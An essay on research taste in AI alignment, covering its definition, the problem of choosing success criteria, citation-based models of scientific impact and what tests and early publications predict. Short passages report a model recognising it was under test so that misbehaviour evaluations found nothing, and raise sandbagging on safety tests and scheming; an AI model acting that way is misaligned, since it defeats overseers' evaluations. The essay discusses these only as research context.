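# Identifying and developing research taste in alignment researchers

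## What research taste is, and why alignment research depends on it

Research taste is good judgement in research decisions that no rule can settle, above all which problem to work on. A scientist uses it to decide, for example, whether a question deserves a year of work, or whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and to detect when they do not. Some alignment researchers change how a model learns. Others study the computation inside it, which is called interpretability, or build tests to catch a model deceiving its users. Much of the work concerns future systems more capable than today's, which might pursue a hidden objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this scheming.

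### A narrow and a broad definition

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, uses the term narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses it for every ambiguous decision in a project, including choosing the problem, guessing whether an experiment will distinguish between two hypotheses, and picking the one claim in a mess of results that is worth writing up.

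Nanda breaks this broad taste into four ingredients. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or likely to waste time. A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher explain or overrule that feeling. In interpretability, this means knowing how language models are built, which techniques exist and what each can reveal. The strategic picture is a sense of what the field needs and what others have already tried. Conviction is enough belief in a direction to continue after failed experiments. It fits awkwardly with the other three because it also keeps people working on bad ideas, and Nanda warns that researchers usually feel confident long before their intuitions are accurate.

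Intuition is the part of research taste that people find hardest to explain. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso calls taste tacit knowledge, a skill that someone can use but cannot fully put into words.

The broad definition covers decisions on very different timescales. Tactical taste is judgement about which experiment to run next or how to interpret a result, and feedback arrives within hours or days. Strategic taste is judgement about which problem or direction to pursue, where feedback takes months or years. Olah points out that a researcher who needs months to test an idea learns only a few times a year whether they chose well.

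The difference in timescale also limits what researchers can measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. But it gives every participant a fixed problem and scores only the experimental part. Forty hours of computing time are enough to show whether a participant designs good experiments, but not whether the problem was worth solving, so a high scorer could still have poor strategic taste.

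### What taste is not

Intelligence and effort do not guarantee taste. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that exceptionally smart and hard-working people sometimes fail to do great research, mainly because they work on unimportant problems. He gives an example from graduate school. DeepMind had just shown a program that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, a method that estimates how valuable each action is. Many researchers rushed to build better versions of Q-learning for the same games. Schulman wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run and had already concluded that Q-learning suited that goal badly, so he stayed with policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the robot's behaviour directly. That work led to the algorithms TRPO, GAE and PPO, which became his best-known contributions.

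A second student who had the same mathematical and coding ability and worked the same hours, but joined the rush to Atari, might well have published sooner, with small improvements that a dozen other groups were about to find. The two would differ only in their choice of problem. But this story comes from someone whose choice succeeded, and students who chose an unfashionable method and got nothing from it seldom write guides to research.

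A researcher can also spend years building technical skill in the wrong area. Garriga-Alonso spent a doctorate mastering Bayesian machine learning, a mathematically attractive approach built on probability theory. Garriga-Alonso tried nearly every idea in the field and could generate new ones at will, but by the end judged that the approach would never work.

A little numerical evidence suggests that taste and general skill differ. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, gave some of its 2026 applicants a structured exercise in judging a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports almost no correlation (0.03) between scores on this exercise and a composite grade for research, technical and soft skills among 393 applicants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these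 applicants had already passed a cut on the composite grade, and a noisy test would correlate little with anything.

Speed and productivity are easier to distinguish from research taste. A researcher who runs experiments twice as fast can still spend them on a question that leads nowhere. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of direction, Nanda says the team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team had a clear metric and worked on improving it, but Nanda doubts having learned much in those months.

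Taste is hardest to tell apart from agreement with one's community, because the community usually does the judging. For example, the benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores AI models by how closely their research proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, match what the same research communities published in 2026. A proposal that no one else pursued counts as a miss, whether it was foolish or ahead of its time. The misses seem more likely to have been foolish, since experts who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. But expert reviewers also absorb their field's habits, and Olah warns that collaborators and advisers heavily shape a researcher's taste.

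In alignment, whether a researcher seems to have good taste also depends on which community is judging. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses an analysis by Roytburg and Miller (2025), who found that researchers who study the social judgement of models and researchers who work on preventing an AI takeover mostly cite their own group. A newcomer with excellent taste by one group's standards could seem to the other to be wasting time.

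### The criterion problem

Anyone who claims that a test or an interview predicts good research has to say what good research is. Psychologists who study hiring call the outcome being predicted the "criterion". The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* quotes the psychologist Robert Thorndike's 1949 remark that the ultimate criterion is "very complex and never completely accessible". Employers therefore settle for outcomes they can observe. For alignment researchers, possible criteria include citations, prizes, adoption of their methods by AI laboratories, and reduced risk from AI, and a researcher can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

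Citations have become a poor guide to who wins prizes in physics. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compares rankings by h-index and by scientific awards for the 1,000 most highly cited researchers in each of four fields. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. In physics the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Over roughly the same period, members of huge collaborations came to dominate the list of highly cited physicists, who by 2019 had an average of 952 co-authors per paper. Across all four fields, the h-index had a correlation of 0.16 with awards in 2019. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors raised this to 0.32, which is still weak.

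Citations also don't measure research quality in general. *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) concludes that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but finds no evidence that they reflect solidity, originality or value to society. Value to society is what most alignment funders are paying for.

Adoption by laboratories sounds closer to the goal. Nanda says Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour and found none, because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about tests with its activity on prompts about real users, subtracted the difference, and could then test the model properly. The technique is very simple, and a reviewer looking for originality might have rejected it, but it was more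 useful to a developer than years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

Yet a method can be useful to a developer without making the world safer. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* poses an open question about situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. More of it might prevent accidents caused by incompetence, but it might also make the model better at sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on safety tests). If both are true, someone who invents a popular way to improve situational awareness reduces one risk and increases another, and researchers who rank those risks differently will disagree about that person's taste.

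Even an undisputed success may reveal little about whether the original problem was well chosen. Early in his doctorate, Schulman worked on getting robots to tie knots, a goal his adviser had set. The project's most influential product was a solution to an unexpected subproblem, planning a robot's path of movement. It is unclear whether that result means knot-tying was a good choice of problem.

A predictor can therefore work for one criterion and fail for another. A predictor's validity is its correlation with a criterion, where 0 means that the predictor is useless and 1 that it is perfect. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared applicants' scores on a commercial coding test with two outcomes in three successive cohorts. The test predicted admission fairly well. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant at random, the admitted one had the higher score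 70% to 78% of the time. The test did not predict how mentors later rated the fellows' work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The programme used coding scores in its selection, which explains some of the contrast, and the mentor ratings cover only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. Still, a programme that checked the test only against admissions would have concluded that it worked.

### Why alignment makes the problem worse

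Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems that may not exist yet. In *TASTE*, a study of how researchers and AI models judge safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton observe that misalignment research often involves forecasting the risks of future AI with no ground truth to check against. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with capabilities research, where a team trying to make models more able can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. The equivalent in alignment would be to deploy a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does.

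Researchers work with stand-ins for the real danger, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can learn about that danger from the results. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task with no clear standard of success, in which human judgement errs systematically. They put strategic taste in the same class, though they describe it as steering a body of research, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing.

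Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this kind of correction, because if they wrongly judged a dangerous system to be safe, it could be put into use before anyone found the error. They focus on research by AI agents, but expect such errors in human research too.

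Nanda is more hopeful about feedback. Models are now capable enough for researchers to study behaviour they couldn't study a year earlier, such as a model noticing that it is being tested. Nanda's team looks for proxy tasks, which are objective tests on present models that should track what will matter later, and tries to reach one within about two weeks of starting to explore. This catches false findings and useless techniques early, and would probably have shortened the months spent on sparse autoencoders. Researchers must still judge whether a proxy task tracks the danger from later systems, and Bowkis and colleagues think people get that judgement wrong. Proxy tasks are therefore better at checking tactical taste than strategic taste.

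Methods in the field are also unsettled. When Nanda's team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but much simpler tools were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. A student who had specialised in the technique because it seemed a safe, established choice would have found its reputation quite different a year later.

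Many of the people making these choices are also new. By a rough estimate, 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Many researchers therefore have not worked long enough to show whether they choose problems well, and there are few experienced researchers to ask. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS described taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate.

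### How numbers about researchers mislead

Attempts to measure taste or predict success run into three common distortions.

Unreliable measurement is the most basic of them. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement would come out the same with other judges or other papers. Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An AI model had written the proposals in response to shared prompts, so they may have differed less in quality than real ones do. But if a study used one such opinion as its criterion, hardly any predictor could look good. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the predictor's and the criterion's reliabilities. If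 a test with reliability 0.8 has a true correlation of 0.5 with research quality, and mentors' ratings of quality have reliability 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people who have already been selected. If a correlation is 0.5 among all applicants, and selection halves the spread of their scores, the correlation among those who remain falls to about 0.28 under the usual statistical assumptions. It falls because the remaining applicants are more alike, even though the test is as good as before. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that an applicant whom mentors ranked for a place had a higher composite grade than an unranked applicant 82% of the time across the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who reached the final stage. The narrower spread of grades at the final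 stage lowers the second figure, while the first is inflated because the composite grade decided who got that far. The same caution applies to Koltun and Hafner's correlations, which describe only highly cited scientists.

In choosing fellows for the summer 2026 cohort, mentors ranked 26% of the final-stage applicants who took the MATS taste exercise and 11% of those who did not. Those who took it already had higher composite grades on average (2.68 against 2.25) and would probably have done better anyway, so we can't conclude that the exercise more than doubled an applicant's chances. A difference that arises because one group was stronger from the start is called a selection effect. The same problem arises when a fellowship or famous laboratory points to the later success of its alumni, because it picked them for their promise.

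## How much researchers differ, and how much of a record is luck

Most employers and funders judge researchers by their track record. A strong record can come from good judgement or from one lucky project. How informative a record is depends on how much the typical success of papers varies between researchers, compared with how much success varies among one researcher's papers. The best-known estimates of both kinds of variation come from physics and measure success by citations, so they share the weaknesses of that measure.

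### The random-impact rule

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the careers of physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main sample included 2,887 physicists who published for at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and produced at least one every five years. They measured a paper's success by its citations in the ten years after publication, counting only citations from other *Physical Review* papers.

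Sinatra and colleagues then found that each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last, or any in between. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in their first 20 years, but the number of papers they write at each stage explains this. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates fixed, the most cited paper came at the same ages as in the real careers.

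This seems to count against the idea that taste grows with experience. If physicists steadily got better at choosing problems, their most cited paper should tend to come late in the sequence of their papers, but it doesn't. Perhaps they learn most of what they ever will about choosing problems before their first few papers, or perhaps their taste improves in ways that citations don't measure.

### Splitting a paper's citations into Q and p

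The random-impact rule would fit a pure lottery, in which every paper draws its citations from the same pool and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. Sinatra and colleagues tried this model first. It failed because some physicists did well consistently. Those whose ordinary papers attracted many citations also had the highest peaks, and a lottery could not reproduce the pattern. So they gave each scientist one additional number, Q:

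citations = Q × p

A scientist's Q stays constant throughout their career. Each paper gets a new p, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. The authors interpret this as a scientist picking a project with random potential p and then raising or lowering that potential by the factor Q. A very highly cited paper needs both a high Q and a high p, but a scientist with any Q can write a paper that nobody cites.

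Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 1.49, 3.31 and 9.99. According to the model, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 and the same output can expect one with 250. If both doubled their output, the first would add about seven citations to their most-cited paper and the second more than 50.

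Most physicists differ by less than this. Sinatra and colleagues estimate the variances of the natural logarithms of Q and p at 0.21 and 0.93, which gives standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.96. Converted back from logarithms, this means a physicist one standard deviation above the middle in Q gets about 1.6 times the citations on every paper, while a paper one standard deviation above the middle in p gets about 2.6 times. A single paper's citations therefore depend much more on p than on its author's Q. Prolific physicists tended to have a higher Q, but the published covariances imply a correlation of only about 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and output.

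### How many papers it takes to see Q

Suppose a funder tries to estimate Q by averaging the log citations of a scientist's *n* papers. The average contains log Q, which has a variance of 0.21 across scientists. It also contains the average of *n* independent draws of luck, which has a variance of 0.93/*n*. The reliability of the record is the share of the total variance that comes from Q:

reliability = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*) = 0.21*n* / (0.21*n* + 0.93)

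The paper does not report these reliabilities, which are calculated from its two variances. The same assumptions give the chance that, of two random physicists with *n* papers each, the one with the better-cited papers has the higher Q.

| Papers in each record | Reliability | Chance that the better record belongs to the person with the higher Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 69% |
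| 3 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 86% |

Many applicants to alignment programmes have only a paper or two. If an applicant has two papers, each with four times the citations of a typical paper, then at a reliability of 0.31 the best estimate of their Q is only about 1.5 times the typical value (4 to the power of 0.31), with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 3.2 times. The applicant is probably better than average, but could easily be worse than a rival whose two papers had few citations.

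Weak evidence is still worth using when there are many applicants. If a programme took the top tenth by their two-paper records, its recruits would typically have a Q about 1.6 times the median, compared with 2.2 times if it could observe Q directly. It would get about half the possible benefit, but it would also turn away nearly two thirds of the applicants whose Q was in the top tenth.

Sinatra and colleagues are more optimistic about long records, and put the error in estimating Q below 10% after 20 papers. Their variances suggest a larger error, since they give a standard error of 0.22 in log Q after 20 papers, or about 24% in Q. Their forecasts also give some reason for caution. When they used a scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index at 40 papers, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated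 forecast.

The table probably overstates how much a new alignment researcher's record can tell a funder. It assumes ten years of citations, and an applicant's papers may be six months old. An adviser may also have chosen the problem, as Schulman's did with knot-tying robots, in which case the paper is weak evidence of the applicant's strategic taste, however many people cite it. But a funder can read the papers and question the applicant about them, which may reveal things a citation count does not. A funder can also start with a small grant and see what the applicant does with it.

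### What is inside Q

The model does not justify calling p "luck". Q is whatever stays the same across a scientist's papers, and p is the residual, meaning whatever makes one paper do better than another. That includes accidents of timing, but also a month of unusual care, a better co-author or a single shrewd choice of problem.

The authors' interpretation is that scientists choose projects at random and differ in what they make of them. Citations cannot confirm this, because they reflect only the product of Q and p. A physicist who always picked problems with twice the usual potential and did an ordinary job on them would have the same citation record as one who picked at random and got twice as much out of every project. A stable talent for choosing problems would therefore be counted in Q, along with technical skill.

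Albert-László Barabási, who co-wrote the paper, reads Q partly as taste. In an interview for Singer's (2016) *Success can come at any age, according to study*, he describes it as how good a scientist is "at picking an idea and turning it into a discovery". Roberta Sinatra is more careful in the same article. She says Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect where someone studied and worked, or their gender.

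The paper leaves this open. It reports that removing any one collaborator barely changes a scientist's Q, but that test would not detect the help of a famous department, which supplies dozens of good collaborators as well as money, students and attention. A physicist in a crowded subfield may also collect more citations on every paper, which would raise Q without any difference in ability.

Everyone in the sample had a career of at least 20 years, and Sinatra and colleagues point out that the data leave out young scientists who quit after a few papers. If many of those who quit had a low Q, Q varies more among beginners than in the sample, and early papers are more informative than the table implies. For example, if the variance of log Q among beginners were 0.42 instead of 0.21, two papers would have a reliability of 0.47. This is range restriction again. But applicants who reach the last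 round of a competitive programme have also been selected, so the lower variance may suit them better.

The evidence that Q is constant is good, but the test behind it is not very sensitive. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each career. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. But with 25 papers in each half, chance could make the estimates differ by a factor of about 1.7, so the test might have missed a 50% increase in Q for some of these physicists. An improvement across the whole group would have been easier to detect, and Sinatra and colleagues found no systematic change.

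### Can reputation produce the same pattern?

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) challenges the model most directly, by showing that a simulation that leaves out differences in talent can also produce scientists with several very successful papers. Simkin starts from evidence that scientists copy many of their references from other papers' reference lists. Simkin and a colleague had earlier used the spread of misprints between lists to estimate that about 80% of citations are copies. About 400 papers even cited an article that does not exist, because researchers forgot to delete a sample reference from a publisher's template.

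In the simulation, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first citations are assigned at random. After that, nine in ten citations are copied from earlier ones, and the rest are self-citations. The chance that a citation is copied rises with the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. Scientists who are lucky early therefore gain a reputation, which attracts more citations to all their papers. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If those 25 papers were distributed among the scientists at random, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

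Simkin also found a mistake in the comparison that favoured Q. Sinatra and colleagues had plotted the success of each scientist's best paper against the average of the rest, but calculated the lottery's prediction the wrong way round, by fixing the best paper and averaging the others. With the calculation corrected on Simkin's simulated data, the Q model still fits better than the lottery, though by much less.

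Simkin's simulation shows that a persistent advantage in citations need not come from better work, but not that reputation is the actual cause. The simulated scientists publish all their papers at once, so the simulation cannot reproduce the order of papers in a career. The reputation explanation looks weakest when that order is considered. If fame drove citations, a physicist's papers should do better after a big success than before it, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. Fame could still raise citations to a scientist's older papers too, which would hide part of the effect.

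The evidence from prizes is also mixed. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index, number of papers or most cited paper, but prize committees also notice reputations. Simkin found only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. Still, 6 of 22 is far above chance, because fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list.

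The same dispute has arisen over uses of the model outside science. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra apply it to films, books and music, and they consider their results consistent with those for scientists. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, replies that if a high Q reflects any ability, it is more likely to be skill at marketing. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) applies these career models to software and also advises against reading Q as ability, partly because in experiments with cultural markets, social influence separated a product's success from its quality.

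Marketing skill and institutional advantages probably both add to the spread in Q, so the variance of 0.21 is better read as a rough upper limit on what stable taste contributes to citations among these physicists, unless people with good taste somehow end up at worse institutions. It is not a limit on how much they differ in choosing problems that are valuable but rarely cited.

### Hot streaks

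The Q model and the reliability table both treat a scientist's papers as independent draws, but *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist's three most cited papers tend to fall close together. The study covered 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. Taken one at a time, each of a scientist's three most cited papers fell at a random point in the career, as the random-impact rule predicts. But the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as they would be if the papers came in random order.

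Liu and colleagues explain this with a small change to the idea of a constant level. In their model, each person has a usual level of performance, which jumps at some point to a higher one, stays there for a few years and then falls back. When they fitted this model to each career, about 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and 68% of those had only one. A streak most often lasted around 3.7 years and typically took up a fifth of the career. It could start anywhere in the sequence of papers, which is why the timing of the biggest success, looked at alone, seems random. Scientists wrote better-cited papers during a streak, but not more of them.

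Scientists still differ in lasting ways under the hot-streak model, and those with a higher usual level also reached a higher level during their streaks. But streaks make a short record harder to interpret. An applicant with three impressive papers in two years may be in the middle of the only streak of their career, in which case a funder who projects that level forward will overestimate them. The same method will underestimate someone whose streak hasn't started yet.

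Streaks also lower the reliability figures, because papers that share the same good luck provide less information about Q than the same number of independent papers. Suppose, for illustration, that the luck of any two papers in a record has a correlation of 0.3. Ten papers would then have a reliability of 0.38 instead of 0.69, slightly below the table's figure for three.

Nobody knows what causes the streaks. Liu and colleagues considered three possible causes: a groundbreaking idea that leads to several papers before its advantage fades, a productive collaboration, and a job that brings better resources for a few years. Each suggested a different shape for the rise and fall, and none alone matched the data as well as a sudden jump and drop. Liu and colleagues suspect a combination of causes. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* adds, from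 later work by Liu, that a period of exploration tends to precede a streak.

That last finding is consistent with a researcher trying several directions, finding a rich one and spending a few years on it. If so, part of what counts as luck in the Q model is the result of a good strategic decision. The number of papers would also overstate the evidence about strategic taste, because ten papers from a single line of work may reflect ten tactical successes but only one choice of direction.

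### Estimates for AI research

For AI research itself, the available numbers are mostly opinions. The best known come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supporting analysis for AI 2027, which is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster an AI company's research would go if all its researchers were as good as its best one, compared with a company where everyone matched the current median. Eight answered, and their median answer was 6.25 times as fast, against Kokotajlo and Lifland's own earlier guess of four times. The two attribute a factor of 3.25 to better selection of experiments, which they take to include coming up with ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results. The claim that the best researchers have about three times the taste of the median comes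 from this factor.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped build, is a successor to this forecast in which research taste is central. In the model, once AI systems can do all of a company's coding, computing power for experiments becomes the main constraint, and further progress depends largely on how much the company learns from each experiment. The model assumes taste follows a lognormal distribution, the same shape Sinatra and colleagues found for Q. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

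A survey of 12 people weakly supports this shape. Their answers implied that a standard deviation makes about as much difference near the top of the distribution as it does across the whole upper half, but so few answers can hardly rule out a much longer tail. The post introducing the model describes many of the model's parameters as intuitive guesses.

The physics figures are surprisingly close to the AI estimate. Q rises by a factor of 1.6 per standard deviation, so a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has about 4.1 times the median Q. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the physics number concerns citations per paper and the AI number is a guess about progress per experiment. Still, both suggest that the best researchers are a few times better than typical ones, and neither supports the idea that some are a hundred times better.

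Surveys may overstate the gap, because people identify the best researcher in their company largely by results, and the person with the best results has usually been lucky as well as good. Given the physics variances, someone near the very top of 1,000 physicists with ten papers each would have papers with about 5.5 times the median citations, but a Q of only about 3.3 times the median. A colleague who judged only by citations would considerably exaggerate the difference. However, survey respondents have watched their colleagues work, and may know who had the idea behind a result.

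Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary as evidence that researchers vary widely in how well they select experiments. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why pay is a bad measure of this skill. By its rough estimates, a few researchers at the leading companies earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn, while a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed how such gaps can arise from small differences in ability. This "superstar effect" requires that one person's work can reach a huge market, and that a larger number of slightly worse people cannot replace the best one. In the 2012 Olympic 100 metres, Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of the silver medallist and received nearly all the attention.

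AI companies meet both conditions. An improvement to one model can reach about a billion users, and a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they end up with the same two insights. The company may then pay vastly more for the star, even though the star's taste is only modestly better.

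Pay also depends on things other than taste. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and many manage teams. Companies may also misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure that quality directly, so it cannot say how much of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect. Its argument is therefore consistent with large differences in taste, but salaries are not evidence of them.

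A small difference in taste can still matter a lot to an alignment organisation. Computing power and experienced mentors are scarce there too, and two decent projects may be worth less than one that solves the right problem. A funder might reasonably pay much more for the slightly better of two researchers if it could identify that person. Judging by citations to two papers from each, it would pick the right one about 69% of the time.

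## What tests, grades and early publications predict

Many applicants to alignment programmes have no papers to judge, so selectors rely instead on test scores, competition results, grades, university names, and performance in interviews or trial tasks. Psychologists and economists have followed people with some of these signals for decades, but they mostly record doctorates, citations, prizes and supervisors' ratings. Their studies can therefore show that a signal predicts a productive career without showing that it predicts good choices of research problem.

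### Ability tests at 13

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, led from Vanderbilt University, is following 5,000 people for 50 years. Its researchers identified them at age 13 by their high scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Vanderbilt's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports on 2,409 adults who had been in the top 1% for ability 25 years earlier. People with different patterns of ability at 13 had followed different careers and done different kinds of creative work.

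The same researchers also worked with a talent search at Duke University to trace 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that by age 40, 37% of them had earned doctorates, 7.5% had become tenured professors and 9% held at least one patent. Only about 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, so the test was very good at finding children who would go into research, although most of the group did not earn a doctorate. But a programme whose applicants have already chosen research gains little from a test that predicts who will choose it.

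### Mathematical Olympiads

Competition results allow a finer comparison because everyone in the sample is exceptional. Each country sends up to six school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where each student works alone on six problems and can score up to 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their later doctorates, papers and citations in mathematics.

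Of all competitors, 22% earned a mathematics doctorate. Among competitors from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning one, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A competitor who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) more than another would therefore be 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate, and would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easy ones.

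Part of this difference comes from who stayed in the field. A competitor who became a brilliant physicist or AI researcher counts in these data as having produced almost nothing. Agarwal and Gaule's second comparison avoids some of this problem by including only people with mathematics doctorates. IMO medallists published more than graduates of the ten leading programmes, and were much further ahead in the rarest honours. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten programme. But only about nine competitors (0.2%) won one, and the prize's age limit of 40 favours mathematicians who develop early.

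*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the comparison to five school Olympiads and 126 scientific prizes. One in 56 IMO gold medallists won a major prize between 2010 and 2023, compared with about one in 4,150 undergraduates from ten leading universities. The undergraduates include law and literature students, so the roughly 75-fold gap exaggerates what the medal adds for someone already in science. Medals in other subjects predicted much less. Chemistry Olympiad alumni had won one prize and biology Olympiad alumni none.

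To test whether the medal itself creates opportunities, Agarwal and Gaule compared competitors just above and just below the score needed for a better medal. Those just above were no more likely to earn a doctorate. This makes it more likely that the score reflects something about the person, though that could be years of training as easily as natural ability.

Olympiads are much better for finding promising people than for ruling others out. Former competitors won 5% of the prizes in the study, and 13% of those in mathematics, so a funder who had backed only competitors would have missed most of the winners. Some of those winners, however, were at school before the contests became popular. Women have also historically made up less than 10% of IMO participants.

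### Grades and the name of a university

Grades are a more common signal than medals, but the evidence that they predict important research is thin. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as an open question how well school grades and entrance exams predict long-term success in science.

Graduate schools could in principle use their own records to check what grades predict, but they know the later output only of the students they admitted. Suppose that an applicant's future output depends equally on grades and on a second, unrelated quality that shows up in reference letters, and that luck accounts for half the variation in output. The correlation between grades and output is then 0.5 among all applicants. If the school admits the best 5% on the two qualities combined, the correlation among its students falls to about 0.12, because students with mediocre grades got in on outstanding letters and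 do nearly as well as the rest. A department that stopped considering grades because of the lower figure would lose a good predictor. The same effect may explain why MATS's coding test predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings.

A university's name is hard to interpret for a different reason: the university may make people productive, or it may just admit people who would have been productive anywhere. Among the ten universities that Agarwal and colleagues examined, Caltech had the highest share of prize winners, at one in 862 undergraduates, nearly five times the average for the ten. But Caltech admits few students and most of them study science, so its lead may be very weak evidence about its teaching.

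Better evidence on the effect of place comes from Olympiad competitors with the same score who grew up in different countries. Agarwal and Gaule found that those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries, received 56% fewer citations, and were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. Competitors from poorer countries may have trained harder for the contest or cared less about mathematics for its own sake, and some took better-paid work. Poorer universities and a lack of money are at least as plausible as causes. If those are the main causes, an applicant who had nobody to ask for help is more promising than one with an identical record who had the support of a famous department.

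### Early publications

A publication record should be a better guide than a school test, since it consists of research. The best-known attempt to use one is a 2012 model by Daniel Acuna and colleagues. It predicts a scientist's future h-index from five facts on their CV: their current h-index, the number of papers they have written, the years since their first paper, the number of different journals they have published in, and the number of their papers in leading journals.

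*On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013) applied this model to the careers of 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. At first the model predicted well, accounting for about 75% of the variation in h-index 15 years later among prominent physicists and biologists.

Most of the apparent success in forecasting scientists' h-indexes came from the fact that an h-index can never go down. Someone with an h-index of 30 today will have at least 30 in ten years, even if they never write another paper. Counting those 30 points as predicted makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

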